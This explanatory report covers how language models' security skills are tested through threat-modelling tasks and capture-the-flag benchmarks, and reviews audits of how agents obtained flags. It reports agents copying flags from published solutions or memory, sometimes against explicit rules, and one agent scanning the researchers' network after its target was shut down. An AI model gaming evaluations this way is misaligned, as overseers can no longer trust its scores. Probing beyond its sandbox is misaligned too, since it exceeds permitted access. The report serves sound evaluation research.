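# Evaluating the security competence of language models on exploitation and design-level tasks

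## Security competence and two ways of testing it

A language model's security competence is its ability to find, explain, exploit or repair weaknesses in computer systems. Researchers test it mainly with exploitation tasks, which require the model to make an attack work against a target, and design-level tasks, which require it to find the security risks in an architecture, meaning a system's services, the connections between them and the settings that govern both. Many exploitation tasks come from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which contestants solve security puzzles to recover a secret string, the flag, that proves they succeeded. Design-level tasks come from threat modelling, in which engineers review a system's design and write down what could go wrong, who could cause it and what would reduce the risk.

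### Weaknesses in code, design and settings

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Most describe a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that someone could exploit or trigger. Exploiting a vulnerability means using it to gain access, change something or disrupt normal operation, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. A vulnerability exists whether or not anyone has an exploit for it. According to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, a vulnerability can enter a system as early as design and as late as deployment.

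A small image-upload service illustrates the differences. It is the sample architecture in *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025), a set of threat-modelling tests for systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A user's request goes first to a content network, which delivers web pages from servers near the user, then to a load balancer, which spreads traffic across the available machines, and then to a web server. The images are in separate storage, and when a user wants to upload or view one, the web server issues a temporary link to it. *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (Baker, 2025) describes such a link as a request that someone with valid credentials has signed in advance and that the storage accepts until a set time.

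Suppose the programmer mishandles unusual file names, so that one of them crashes the web server. This is a bug, which *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) defines as an implementation-level software problem. Suppose instead that the code is sound, but the specification lets any logged-in user have a link to any image because nobody asked whether users should see each other's pictures. The same paper calls this a flaw, a mistake or oversight in the design. An operator might also leave the storage open to the public, so that anyone can view the images without a link. This is a misconfiguration, which NIST's *misconfiguration* entry describes as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities.

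NIST generally counts both software flaws and configuration issues as vulnerabilities, but one of its validation programmes uses the term only for software flaws. Two benchmarks that report the share of "vulnerabilities found" may therefore measure different things.

Misconfiguration rose from fifth place in 2021 to second in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), a ranking by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP attributes the rise to the growing share of application behaviour that depends on configuration. Insecure design is a separate category and ranks sixth. Its rank may be too low, because the data mostly cover what the industry can test for automatically, and a scanner cannot determine whether users were meant to see each other's pictures.

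The image service also shows how a system of correct parts can be insecure. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains that a temporary link carries the permissions of whoever created it, that anyone who holds the link can use it repeatedly until it expires, and that an upload under an existing name replaces the existing file. Even if the web server signs links properly and the storage checks signatures properly, a user may still be able to read or overwrite a stranger's picture, because neither part checks who owns it. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes the general pattern, in which someone without permission for an action gets a more privileged party (the deputy, here the web server) to perform it for them.

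In *Threat Modeling*, an introduction to the method as Microsoft practises it, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues argue more broadly that engineers cannot yet show that components which each resist a threat will still resist it when combined. They add that threats often appear only when systems are connected, because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

### Data flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

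Threat modellers usually begin with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes that handle data, data stores that keep it, and the flows between them. In the image service, the user is an external entity, the content network, load balancer and web server are processes, and the image storage is a data store.

The analyst then draws trust boundaries on the diagram, marking the points where data or requests pass between parts with different levels of trust or privilege. Microsoft's training page *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* calls for authentication, authorisation and validation on every flow that crosses one. In the example, the obvious boundary lies between the user and the content network. The temporary link creates another crossing, because it lets the user reach the storage without passing through the web server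 again. A reviewer who checked only the first boundary would miss this crossing. Hernan and colleagues consider trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the diagram, so two competent analysts may draw them differently.

STRIDE sorts threats into six categories, each of which violates one desirable property of a system. The questions in the right-hand column apply these categories to the image service.

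| Threat | Property at stake | A question about the image service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Can someone pose as another user when asking for a link? |
| Tampering | Integrity | Can an upload replace a picture that belongs to someone else? |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Could a user deny an upload because no log recorded it? |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Who can open a link after its owner forwards it? |
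| Denial of service | Availability | Can one user fill the storage? |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Can an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers? |

Which of the six questions the analyst asks about an element depends on its type. In the scheme of Hernan and colleagues, processes face all six threats, external entities face spoofing and repudiation, and stores and flows face tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. For the image service this gives 38 questions: 2 about the user, 18 about the three processes, 3 about the storage and 15 about the five flows, the fifth being the user's direct traffic with the storage. If the analyst treated the load balancer and the web server as a single process, the same system would give 29 questions.

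A checklist like this helps prevent forgetting a category, but it can still miss threats. arc42, a public reference on software architecture and quality, notes that no STRIDE category catches fraud committed through legitimate features. It adds that one wrong assumption, such as that the internal network is safe, can make a whole class of threats look harmless.

### What each kind of task asks, and who decides

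To turn the image service into an exploitation task, testers would build an isolated copy with a known weakness and place a flag in storage that ordinary users are not allowed to read. The model would get an ordinary user's access, some software tools and a time limit. It would pass if it returned the flag. It would need to find only one working route and would not have to report any other weaknesses it noticed.

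In a design-level task, the model receives a description of the system, often as infrastructure as code (IaC), which consists of files that define servers, networks and permissions so that a cloud platform can build the system automatically. The model must list the threats, connect each to the parts it affects and propose remedies. A good answer would include the missing ownership check, and probably links that stay valid for too long and uploads that leave no log entry. Nothing has to run, and the model does not have to show that an attacker could exploit any of these weaknesses. It could even earn credit for the ownership check by naming that risk for every system with a storage service.

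Every test needs a scoring oracle, which is whatever decides that an answer is right. For a CTF challenge, the oracle is the flag. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one, so no expert has to read the answer. Because this pass-or-fail result is crude, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) also gives partial credit for checkpoints along the way. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a trace-level study of CTF agents, notes that checking the flag does not show how the agent found it.

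A list of threats has no comparable end point. The 38 questions above may produce twenty threats or sixty, depending on how finely the analyst divides them. Hernan and colleagues concede that there is no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model, so evaluators usually compare it with a reference list written by experts. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* that experts disagree, work at different levels of abstraction or miss things. In their view, the number of valid threats to a system has "no theoretical upper limit", which makes completeness hard to judge without an external oracle. They instead use applications with a known set of vulnerabilities that the model must find, though it is still unclear how to treat everything else the model reports.

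### Recall, precision and construct validity

Two ratios describe how well a list of findings matches a reference. Recall is the share of real problems that the model reported, and precision is the share of reported problems that are real:

- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

A true positive is a real problem that the model reported, a false negative is a real problem that it missed, and a false positive is a reported problem that does not exist.

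Suppose experts list 10 threats to the image service, and a model reports 12, of which 8 match the experts' list. The model's recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67%. Another reviewer then examines the 4 unmatched items and decides that 2 are genuine threats the experts overlooked. There are now 12 known threats, and the model found 10 of them, so its recall and precision both become 10 out of 12, or about 83%, even though its answer hasn't changed.

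Recall alone is easy to inflate. A model that reported 100 threats, including all 10 on the original list, would score 100% on recall but 10% on precision, and an engineer would have to read through 90 useless warnings. Design-level studies often rely on recall. Munshi and colleagues measure threat identification as the percentage of reference threats that a model captures. Adamov and colleagues also ignore false positives in their coverage score, reasoning that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability. This is a fair reason not to count the extra threats as errors, but it does not show that they are useful, and Adamov and colleagues accept that a tool can reach high recall while producing irrelevant threats.

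A test can measure the wrong thing even if its oracle is flawless. This is a problem of construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, where researchers had to measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question. It includes content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of that ability, and ecological validity, which is how relevant the test is to real settings.

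A flag from the image service is strong evidence that the model could find and use that weakness in that environment, but it is limited evidence of general security competence because one route into one service leaves most of that competence untested. Bean and colleagues also warn that tasks can require abilities nobody meant to measure. A model may understand a weakness but fail to get the flag because it handles a command-line tool badly, or understand a threat but lose the point because it chose the wrong category label.

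Such problems are common in language-model benchmarks. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The sample covers conference papers on all subjects up to 2024, so these figures are a reason to check security benchmarks for the same problems, but they don't show whether any particular benchmark has them.

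### The objection to capture-the-flag tests

Critics of CTF testing mostly question its construct validity. Munshi and colleagues describe CTF challenges and exploitation tasks as "gamified, bounded tasks" that fail to reflect the complexity of real cloud infrastructure. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, objects to isolated tasks with a single objective and known vulnerabilities. *CyberFactory* (2026) accepts that such benchmarks are well scoped and executable, but argues that their origin in competitions limits how directly they measure real security work.

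The image service illustrates the critics' point. In a contest, the solver knows that the author has put a weakness into the service, but an engineer reviewing a real service does not know whether there is anything serious to find. There may be five problems and time to fix only two, and the worst may lie in a connection between components that cannot be seen in any one component's code. Success at CTF benchmarks such as Cybench, a collection of contest challenges, does not establish that a model can judge whether a service has serious problems or which ones to fix first.

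The other complaint is that models may have seen contest players' published solutions in training, a problem known as contamination. *CTFusion* (2026) compared a fixed CTF benchmark with live contests whose challenges were new, and found that average accuracy was roughly twice as high on the fixed benchmark. An agent with a web search tool often retrieved published solutions and sometimes copied the flag from them. The copying proves that an agent can get a flag without solving the challenge. The accuracy gap is weaker evidence of such shortcuts, because the live challenges may also have been harder.

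Defenders of CTF tests can answer that the results are checkable because the tasks are bounded. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, attributes the popularity of CTF evaluation to its task-oriented structure and "automatically verifiable outcomes". A model cannot obtain a flag by writing persuasively about security, and two laboratories that run the same challenge will agree on whether it succeeded. The objection therefore counts against inferring architectural judgement from flags, but much less against the narrower claim that a model can carry out attacks of a certain kind, provided someone has ruled out copied solutions.

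Design-level tests may also reward memory. Munshi and colleagues published their scenarios openly, so later models may have been trained on them. Adamov and colleagues feared that GPT-5, the model they tested, had already been trained on material about their two applications, so they renamed both before giving it the diagrams. Design-level answers also cannot be graded by a program that compares strings. If the reference list has "temporary links remain valid too long" and the model's answer is "the storage does not limit how long access lasts", somebody has to decide whether the two describe the same threat, and the score depends on that decision.

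## Capture-the-flag benchmarks

A CTF benchmark is a fixed set of contest challenges that researchers have repackaged so that software can give each one to a model and check the flag it submits. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of security tests, identifies four common parts: an isolated target, the model's starting information, its tools and a grader.

### Building and running a benchmark

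The challenges come from contests designed for people. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) draws on the contest held during New York University's annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week. The researchers kept 200 of 568 challenges, dating from 2017 to 2023 and spanning six categories, after checking by hand that each of the 200 still worked.

| Category | Challenges | What the solver typically has to do |
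|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | Recover a secret from weak or badly used encryption |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | Work out what a compiled program does without its source code |
| Binary exploitation | 39 | Use a memory error in a compiled program to gain access |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | Varied work, such as analysing data or a mobile app |
| Web | 19 | Exploit a flaw in a website |
| Forensics | 15 | Recover hidden data from damaged files or recorded network traffic |

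Cryptography and reverse engineering challenges make up more than half of the set, so they affect a model's overall score far more than the 19 web challenges, which are the most similar to the image-upload service.

The target usually runs in a container, a package of software kept apart from the rest of the computer. *InterCode* (2023), which introduced an earlier benchmark, calls containers crucial because the necessary commands could irreversibly damage a real system. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) puts the model in one container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux used for security testing, and any servers it must attack in others. In one of its login challenges, the model also gets a copy of the server's code with a dummy flag in it. The real flag is only on the running server, so the model can't find it just by reading the files.

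Isolation can fail. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe a run in which the agent continued after they had shut down the target. It scanned their local network and began probing other machines before they stopped it.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, and its harness is the software that provides its tools and instructions and sets its limits. Shao and colleagues' harness lets the model run commands, create files, translate compiled programs back into readable code, check a flag and give up. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses its next action.

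Limits on rounds, time and spending differ widely between studies. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 rounds of action and reply per challenge, while Shao and colleagues gave each model 48 hours and five attempts at every challenge. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* sets a maximum cost of $3 per attempt and counts anything above it as a failure. A failed challenge can therefore mean that the model lacked the skill or that it ran out of rounds, time or money.

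The pass rate is the share of challenges for which the model returns the right flag, whatever route it took.

### From InterCode-CTF to Cybench

InterCode-CTF was released in 2023 with 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice platform for high-school students. The challenges were easy. Zhang and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators took 3.5 minutes on average to solve one. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 in the first evaluation. By December 2024, OpenAI models had solved 81 of 85 challenges in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which excluded 15 that mostly relied on missing web resources or required the model to see images. The paper compares its 95% success rate with an earlier agent's 72%, but that agent was tested on all 100 challenges, so it solved 72 challenges to the newer agents' 81.

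NYU CTF Bench was much harder for the models of its time. Shao and colleagues tested five models in 2024. GPT-4 did best, with results by category that add up to 10 passes in 200, and two open models passed nothing. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 final, 1,500 points to 1,321, but scored zero on the 2023 final. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ended, so memorization may explain some of the 2022 result. *CTFusion* uses live contests because of this risk.

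Cybench, published in August 2024, raised the difficulty to professional level. Its 40 challenges come from four contests held between 2022 and 2024, and each has a solution script that confirms it can be solved. Shao and colleagues had measured difficulty by contest organisers' subjective point values. Zhang and colleagues instead used first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing 7 of the 40. Without hints, no model passed a challenge that took the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

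### The saturation of Cybench

That ceiling no longer holds. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for its Claude Opus 4.6 model in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. Anthropic called Cybench saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that the benchmark could hardly register further improvement. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes Cybench as "no longer sufficiently informative" about the capabilities of frontier models.

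| Published | Model | Average pass rate for a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

Anthropic left out 3 of the benchmark's 40 challenges in February and 5 in April, citing infrastructure problems and, in February, lack of time. Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 that remained in April in all ten attempts.

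The February scores were also too low. Anthropic later found that its grader had marked some correct submissions as wrong. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the April card, gives revised scores of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may come from the slightly different selection of challenges.

The rise from 17.5% to 100% also reflects changes in the setup given to the models. In 2024 the agent had to finish within 15 rounds and kept only the last three in memory, whereas Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a code editor and several parallel terminal sessions.

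Models still could not pass every CTF challenge after Cybench was saturated. The February card also covers harder challenges that Anthropic developed with outside experts. On the combined set, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 2 of 18 cryptography challenges and 2 of 7 binary exploitation challenges, even with 30 attempts at each.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own graded suite of CTF challenges. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time.

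### DeepRed's lower scores

Also in April 2026, Al-Kaswan and colleagues reported far lower results on DeepRed, their benchmark of ten challenges. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the intermediate steps on average, the second-best 22%, and the weakest 5%. The researchers chose challenges of low to moderate difficulty, so harder puzzles probably don't explain the lower results.

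Cybench and DeepRed differ in what they give the agent at the start. A Cybench challenge comes with a description and often with files to study, and a CTF challenge typically tests a single skill. A DeepRed agent gets the network address of a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and has to discover what is running on it. It must then break in and usually turn ordinary user access into administrator access.

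Agents did best when they could exploit a familiar weakness in a website and then gain more privileges in a familiar way, and worst when they had to find something unusual. Some gained an ordinary user's access and searched for the flag without trying to become administrator. Others repeated commands that had already failed, or redid work because they had not saved their results.

DeepRed and Anthropic's Cybench results also have no models in common. For DeepRed, Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and none of the ten they tested came from Anthropic. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the gap comes from the setting and how much from the models.

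The 60-step limit probably mattered less. Several models used nearly all their steps, including GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which averaged 57, but the researchers found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 and then tended to get lost. DeepRed is good evidence that moderately priced models of early 2026 struggled to attack an unfamiliar machine from the outside, but it provides little evidence about the models that saturated Cybench.

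The two percentages also measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts that ended with a flag, while DeepRed's is the share of steps completed toward one. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag in any of DeepRed's ten challenges, so a score based only on the flag would have been zero for every agent.

### Partial credit

Cybench and DeepRed award partial credit in different ways. Cybench divides each challenge into subtasks, a series of questions that ends with a request for the flag. For the login challenge, the first question is which file contains the account details, and the second is which file contains the flaw in the one-time code check. A model that answers four of five questions correctly scores 80%.

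In 2024, scoring subtasks as well as whole challenges changed how models ranked, because it counted partial progress that a yes-or-no score leaves out. OpenAI's o1-preview passed only 10% of the challenges without help, compared with 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it came first on subtasks with 46.8%, against 43.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

However, the questions give the model hints. Asking where the flaw lies in the one-time code check tells the model that the check has a flaw. A subtask score therefore measures how well a model follows steps an expert has laid out, which is easier than working out those steps itself.

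DeepRed awards credit after the run, so the scoring gives the agent no hints. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took checkpoints from published solutions, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining a first foothold, and compared them with the trace, the full record of what the agent did and saw. Each checkpoint counts equally, so a score of 35% may come mostly from early reconnaissance, where many agents made progress, and does not mean that the agent overcame a third of the difficulty. An agent could also lose credit for finding a route missing from the published solution, although the researchers saw no such case in the runs they checked by hand.

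Partial credit brings back some of the judgement that a flag check was meant to remove, because a rater has to decide whether the agent reached a checkpoint. Pairs of human raters who examined 60 traces agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Grading a trace could take them hours at first, so the researchers had one language model summarise the trace and another judge the summary. The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters, but when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa fell below zero whichever model judged them.

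### Repeated attempts, harnesses and budgets

A model may pass a challenge on one attempt and fail it on the next under identical settings. Researchers therefore report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, or pass@*k*, the share of challenges that the model passes at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

- chance of at least one pass in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

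A model that solves a challenge on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail every time, but the gain from retrying can still be large. On InterCode-CTF, Turtayev and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 challenges with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. The score over many attempts is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and pass@1 to someone who relies on a single run.

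Changes to the harness raised the score even more. Turtayev and colleagues gave the agent more tools, its full history, 30 turns instead of 10, and instructions to reason before each action. With GPT-4o doing the planning and acting, the agent passed 79 of 85 challenges in five attempts. The same model had passed 43 in ten attempts with the basic harness. This is strong evidence that a low score can reflect a poor harness, and it undercuts earlier studies that inferred weak hacking ability from low scores.

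The researchers then took their best version, which used o1-preview for planning and solved 81 challenges, and changed one feature at a time. It solved 10 fewer when GPT-4o was replaced with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and 8 fewer without a feature that made the model write its commands and flags in the correct format. The formatting feature therefore helped almost as much as the larger model, even though formatting has little to do with security skill.

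A richer harness does not help every model. Zhang and colleagues gave two models a terminal that stayed open between commands and counted the best of three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 7 solved challenges to 8, while GPT-4o fell from 7 to 4. Each of the 40 challenges is worth 2.5 percentage points, so Claude's gain may be noise. GPT-4o's drop is larger, and the researchers suggest that the added complexity hindered it.

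There is less evidence about sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Shao and colleagues give the default temperature as one reason their scores varied. Turtayev and colleagues kept the temperature constant, while Anthropic used default settings, as did Al-Kaswan and colleagues. These results therefore can't be used to separate the effect of temperature from ordinary variation between runs.

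The token budget has a much clearer effect. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In another analysis, AISI reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. At the 50-million limit, an average run cost about $10. The $3 limit in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* may therefore have prevented some successes, although that paper's challenges and models differ from AISI's.

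AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens on some tests so that it can estimate models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Without the cap, recent models succeed too often for the calculation to work. The capped scores are useful for comparing models, but they understate what each model can do.

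AISI's findings may not carry over to design-level tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit, and barely helps where feedback is missing or late. An agent gets feedback from a CTF target after every command, but it gets none from a written description of an architecture.

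### What a flag shows about a model

Cybench's login challenge contains two weaknesses. The files expose a username and password, and a programming error lets an attacker bypass the one-time code. A model that obtains the flag without a shortcut has found both weaknesses and combined them into a working attack. This is better evidence of practical skill than a correct answer in a multiple-choice test, because the model had to carry out the attack. Failure to obtain the flag is weaker evidence that a model lacks the skill, since a larger budget or a better harness might have let it succeed.

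As with the image service, capturing the flag does not show whether the model would have noticed other weaknesses or could judge which one mattered most. AISI notes that even expert-level challenges "only test specific skills in isolation", whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI tests such sequences separately, on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Al-Kaswan and colleagues add that CTF challenges leave out real-world factors such as stealth and interaction with defenders.

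The owner of the login page would also need advice on repair, but the model can earn full marks without considering repair at all. Although fixing either weakness would block this attack, one fix might be urgent while the other could wait. The exposed password could also give access to other systems, and a hasty change to the one-time code check could lock out legitimate users.

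## Audits of how models obtained their flags

A pass rate counts a flag the same way whether the model obtained it by attacking the target or copied it from a published solution. Telling the two apart requires reading the trace, and a single run can fill more than a hundred messages. Since late 2025, several groups have audited traces in bulk, using language models for most of the reading. Their estimates of the frequency of shortcuts range from 0.3% of runs to more than a third of passes. The estimates differ largely because the groups counted different things and gave the agents different tools and rules.

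### Tracing a flag to its source

In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* presented CTF-Abacus, a method for identifying a flag's source from a trace. The researchers applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The 240 challenges came from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, the small benchmark CTFTiny and the training platform Hack The Box.

CTF-Abacus splits a run into steps, each consisting of one action and the reply the agent received. A judge model labels every step with a technique and a phase of a penetration test (an authorised attack to find weaknesses in a system). A program then determines whether the flag first appeared in output from the test environment, in an outside source or in the agent's own reasoning. The judge also identifies the first step, if any, that genuinely attacked the target. If this step came before the flag, the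 run counts as a genuine solve. If the flag came from the environment but the judge found no such step, the run counts as an "undemonstrated exploit".

The agents recovered 1,056 flags in all.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| The agent's reasoning, where human reviewers confirmed that it had worked out the answer | 115 | 10.9% |
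| The test environment, with no attack that the judge could identify | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory of training data, or a solution the agent looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol independently judged every run, because a judge might favour agents from its own model family. The main results use Claude's labels. Security researchers then re-judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 93.5% of the genuine-solve labels and 86.7% of the undemonstrated-exploit labels. People also reviewed all 127 flags that had first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

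The share of flags that followed an attack ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on CTFTiny. For the rest, the judge saw no attack, which does not by itself show that the model cheated. The same action can be sound analysis in one run and a lucky find in another. Some challenges also require no attack. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) describes three InterCode-CTF challenges that a solver completes by running a supplied script.

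The judges also had no reference solutions, which makes an unusual but legitimate route harder to recognise. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that in CAISI's own audits, the reviewing models became much more reliable on CTF challenges once they had the intended solutions to compare with.

CTF-Abacus credited only flags that followed an attack, which lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures are probably percentage points, since the rule removes 27.1% of all recovered flags. Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop, because the rule also rejects 115 flags that agents worked out in their reasoning. If those counted, the average drop would shrink from about 21 points to about 12.

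The corrections also changed the order of the models. The pooled rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. On single benchmarks it ranged from −0.06 for Hack The Box to 0.88 for Cybench. All six models lost similar amounts overall, so the new order does not mean that some took far more shortcuts than others, and two models could change places in the overall ranking only if their original scores were within about five points of each other. The size of the correction depended more on the benchmark than on the model, averaging 11.4% on CTFTiny and 29.8% on InterCode-CTF.

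Deleting a few faulty challenges would not fix the scores. Of the 196 challenges in which at least one model recovered the flag, every recovery followed an attack in 46.4%, and only some did in 40.3%. All six models obtained the flag without an attack in only five challenges. Checking only the command that first produced the flag is also no substitute for reading the whole trace. A keyword detector that did this raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those that followed an attack.

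Some models took shortcuts when the test was broken. In one Cybench run, a network failure kept Claude Opus 4.8 from reaching the target, so it took the flag from the contest organisers' published solution. In an InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and stated the flag from memory. These runs are not fair passes, but they don't show that the models would have failed if the tests had worked.

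### Shortcuts with and without a rule against them

CTF-Abacus did not test whether agents would behave differently under different instructions. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, did so in July 2026 with 22 models and 23 medium-difficulty challenges from Cybench. Every agent had a web search tool and up to 30 minutes per challenge, and every model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts:

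- The baseline prompt contained nothing about cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, without looking up the solution or reading the flag from the test environment.
- The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions, warned that the researchers were monitoring the run and threatened automatic failure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each trace, and a pattern-matching program then searched for shortcuts that the model had missed. Where the two disagreed, the model judged the trace again, and a person resolved any remaining disagreements.

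Besides the pass rate, the researchers report a solve rate and a cheat propensity. The solve rate leaves out passes in which the model used or attempted a prohibited shortcut. Cheat propensity is the share of challenges on which the model attempted such a shortcut, whether or not it got the flag.

| Prompt | Pass rate | Solve rate | Cheat propensity | Passes involving a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
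| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% | 78 of 210 |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% | 30 of 204 |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% | 11 of 185 |

The pass rates in the last two rows are calculated from the paper's counts. The standard row covers 21 models because it excludes Grok 4.20, which ended most of its runs under the standard prompt without doing anything.

Twenty-one of the 22 models took or attempted shortcuts under the baseline prompt, but calling this cheating is questionable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The researchers had supplied a search tool and had not forbidden its use, so a model that looked up a solution under the baseline prompt broke no rule it had been given, and searching could reasonably be interpreted as within scope.

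In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of CAISI instead define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the result is no longer valid. By that definition, the look-ups are cheating regardless of what the prompt allowed. A baseline look-up may therefore be a good reason to correct a model's score even if it wasn't misconduct.

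Human contestants search the web too. *CTFusion* describes looking up techniques and similar cases as a normal part of play, and Kouremetis and colleagues also permit it. But contestants can't look up a published solution to the challenge itself, because none exists while the contest is running.

Under the strict counting rule, a search query that names the contest and the challenge counts as cheating even if it returns nothing. A model that ran such a search, found nothing, and then solved the challenge unaided would get no credit for a clean solve.

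### What Claude Opus 4.8 could do without shortcuts

A baseline solve rate can greatly overstate how many challenges a model solves cleanly. Under the baseline prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, 8 of them cleanly and 11 with a shortcut. It also attempted shortcuts on 4 challenges that it failed. Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times, the approximate ratio of all passes to clean ones.

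Under the standard prompt, the same model passed 20 challenges, all cleanly, and its solve rate rose from 35% to 87%. The raw baseline score of 19 was thus much closer than the corrected score of 8 to what the model could do without shortcuts. The solve rate counts only the challenges a model solved cleanly, so it can be far below what the model is able to solve when a shortcut is available and not forbidden.

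The jump of 12 challenges is unlikely to be due to chance, since the researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 3 clean solves to 10, and GPT-5.4 from 2 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 then fell to 14 under the severe prompt, which is also more than the expected noise. The threat of automatic failure may have discouraged it from trying some legitimate approaches, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

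Across the models as a group, the gap between the pass rate and the solve rate was about 15 percentage points under the baseline prompt. Under the standard prompt, the solve rate was about 10 points higher, while the pass rate hardly changed. So in many cases, a model that took the shortcut could probably have solved the task without it.

On the hardest challenges, shortcuts made up for missing ability. Under the baseline prompt, models passed three of the cryptography challenges a total of 20 times, always with a shortcut. Across all three prompts, only one of their 195 attempts at these challenges was a clean solve. One of the three challenges, robust-cbc, also appears in the CTF-Abacus study, where all six models obtained its flag without carrying out the intended attack.

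Kouremetis and colleagues checked whether models had looked up solutions or read answers from the test environment. These checks would not detect a model that remembered a published solution from its training, so a solve that passed them may still not be original work. This is possible for any of the models because the challenges date from 2022 to 2024.

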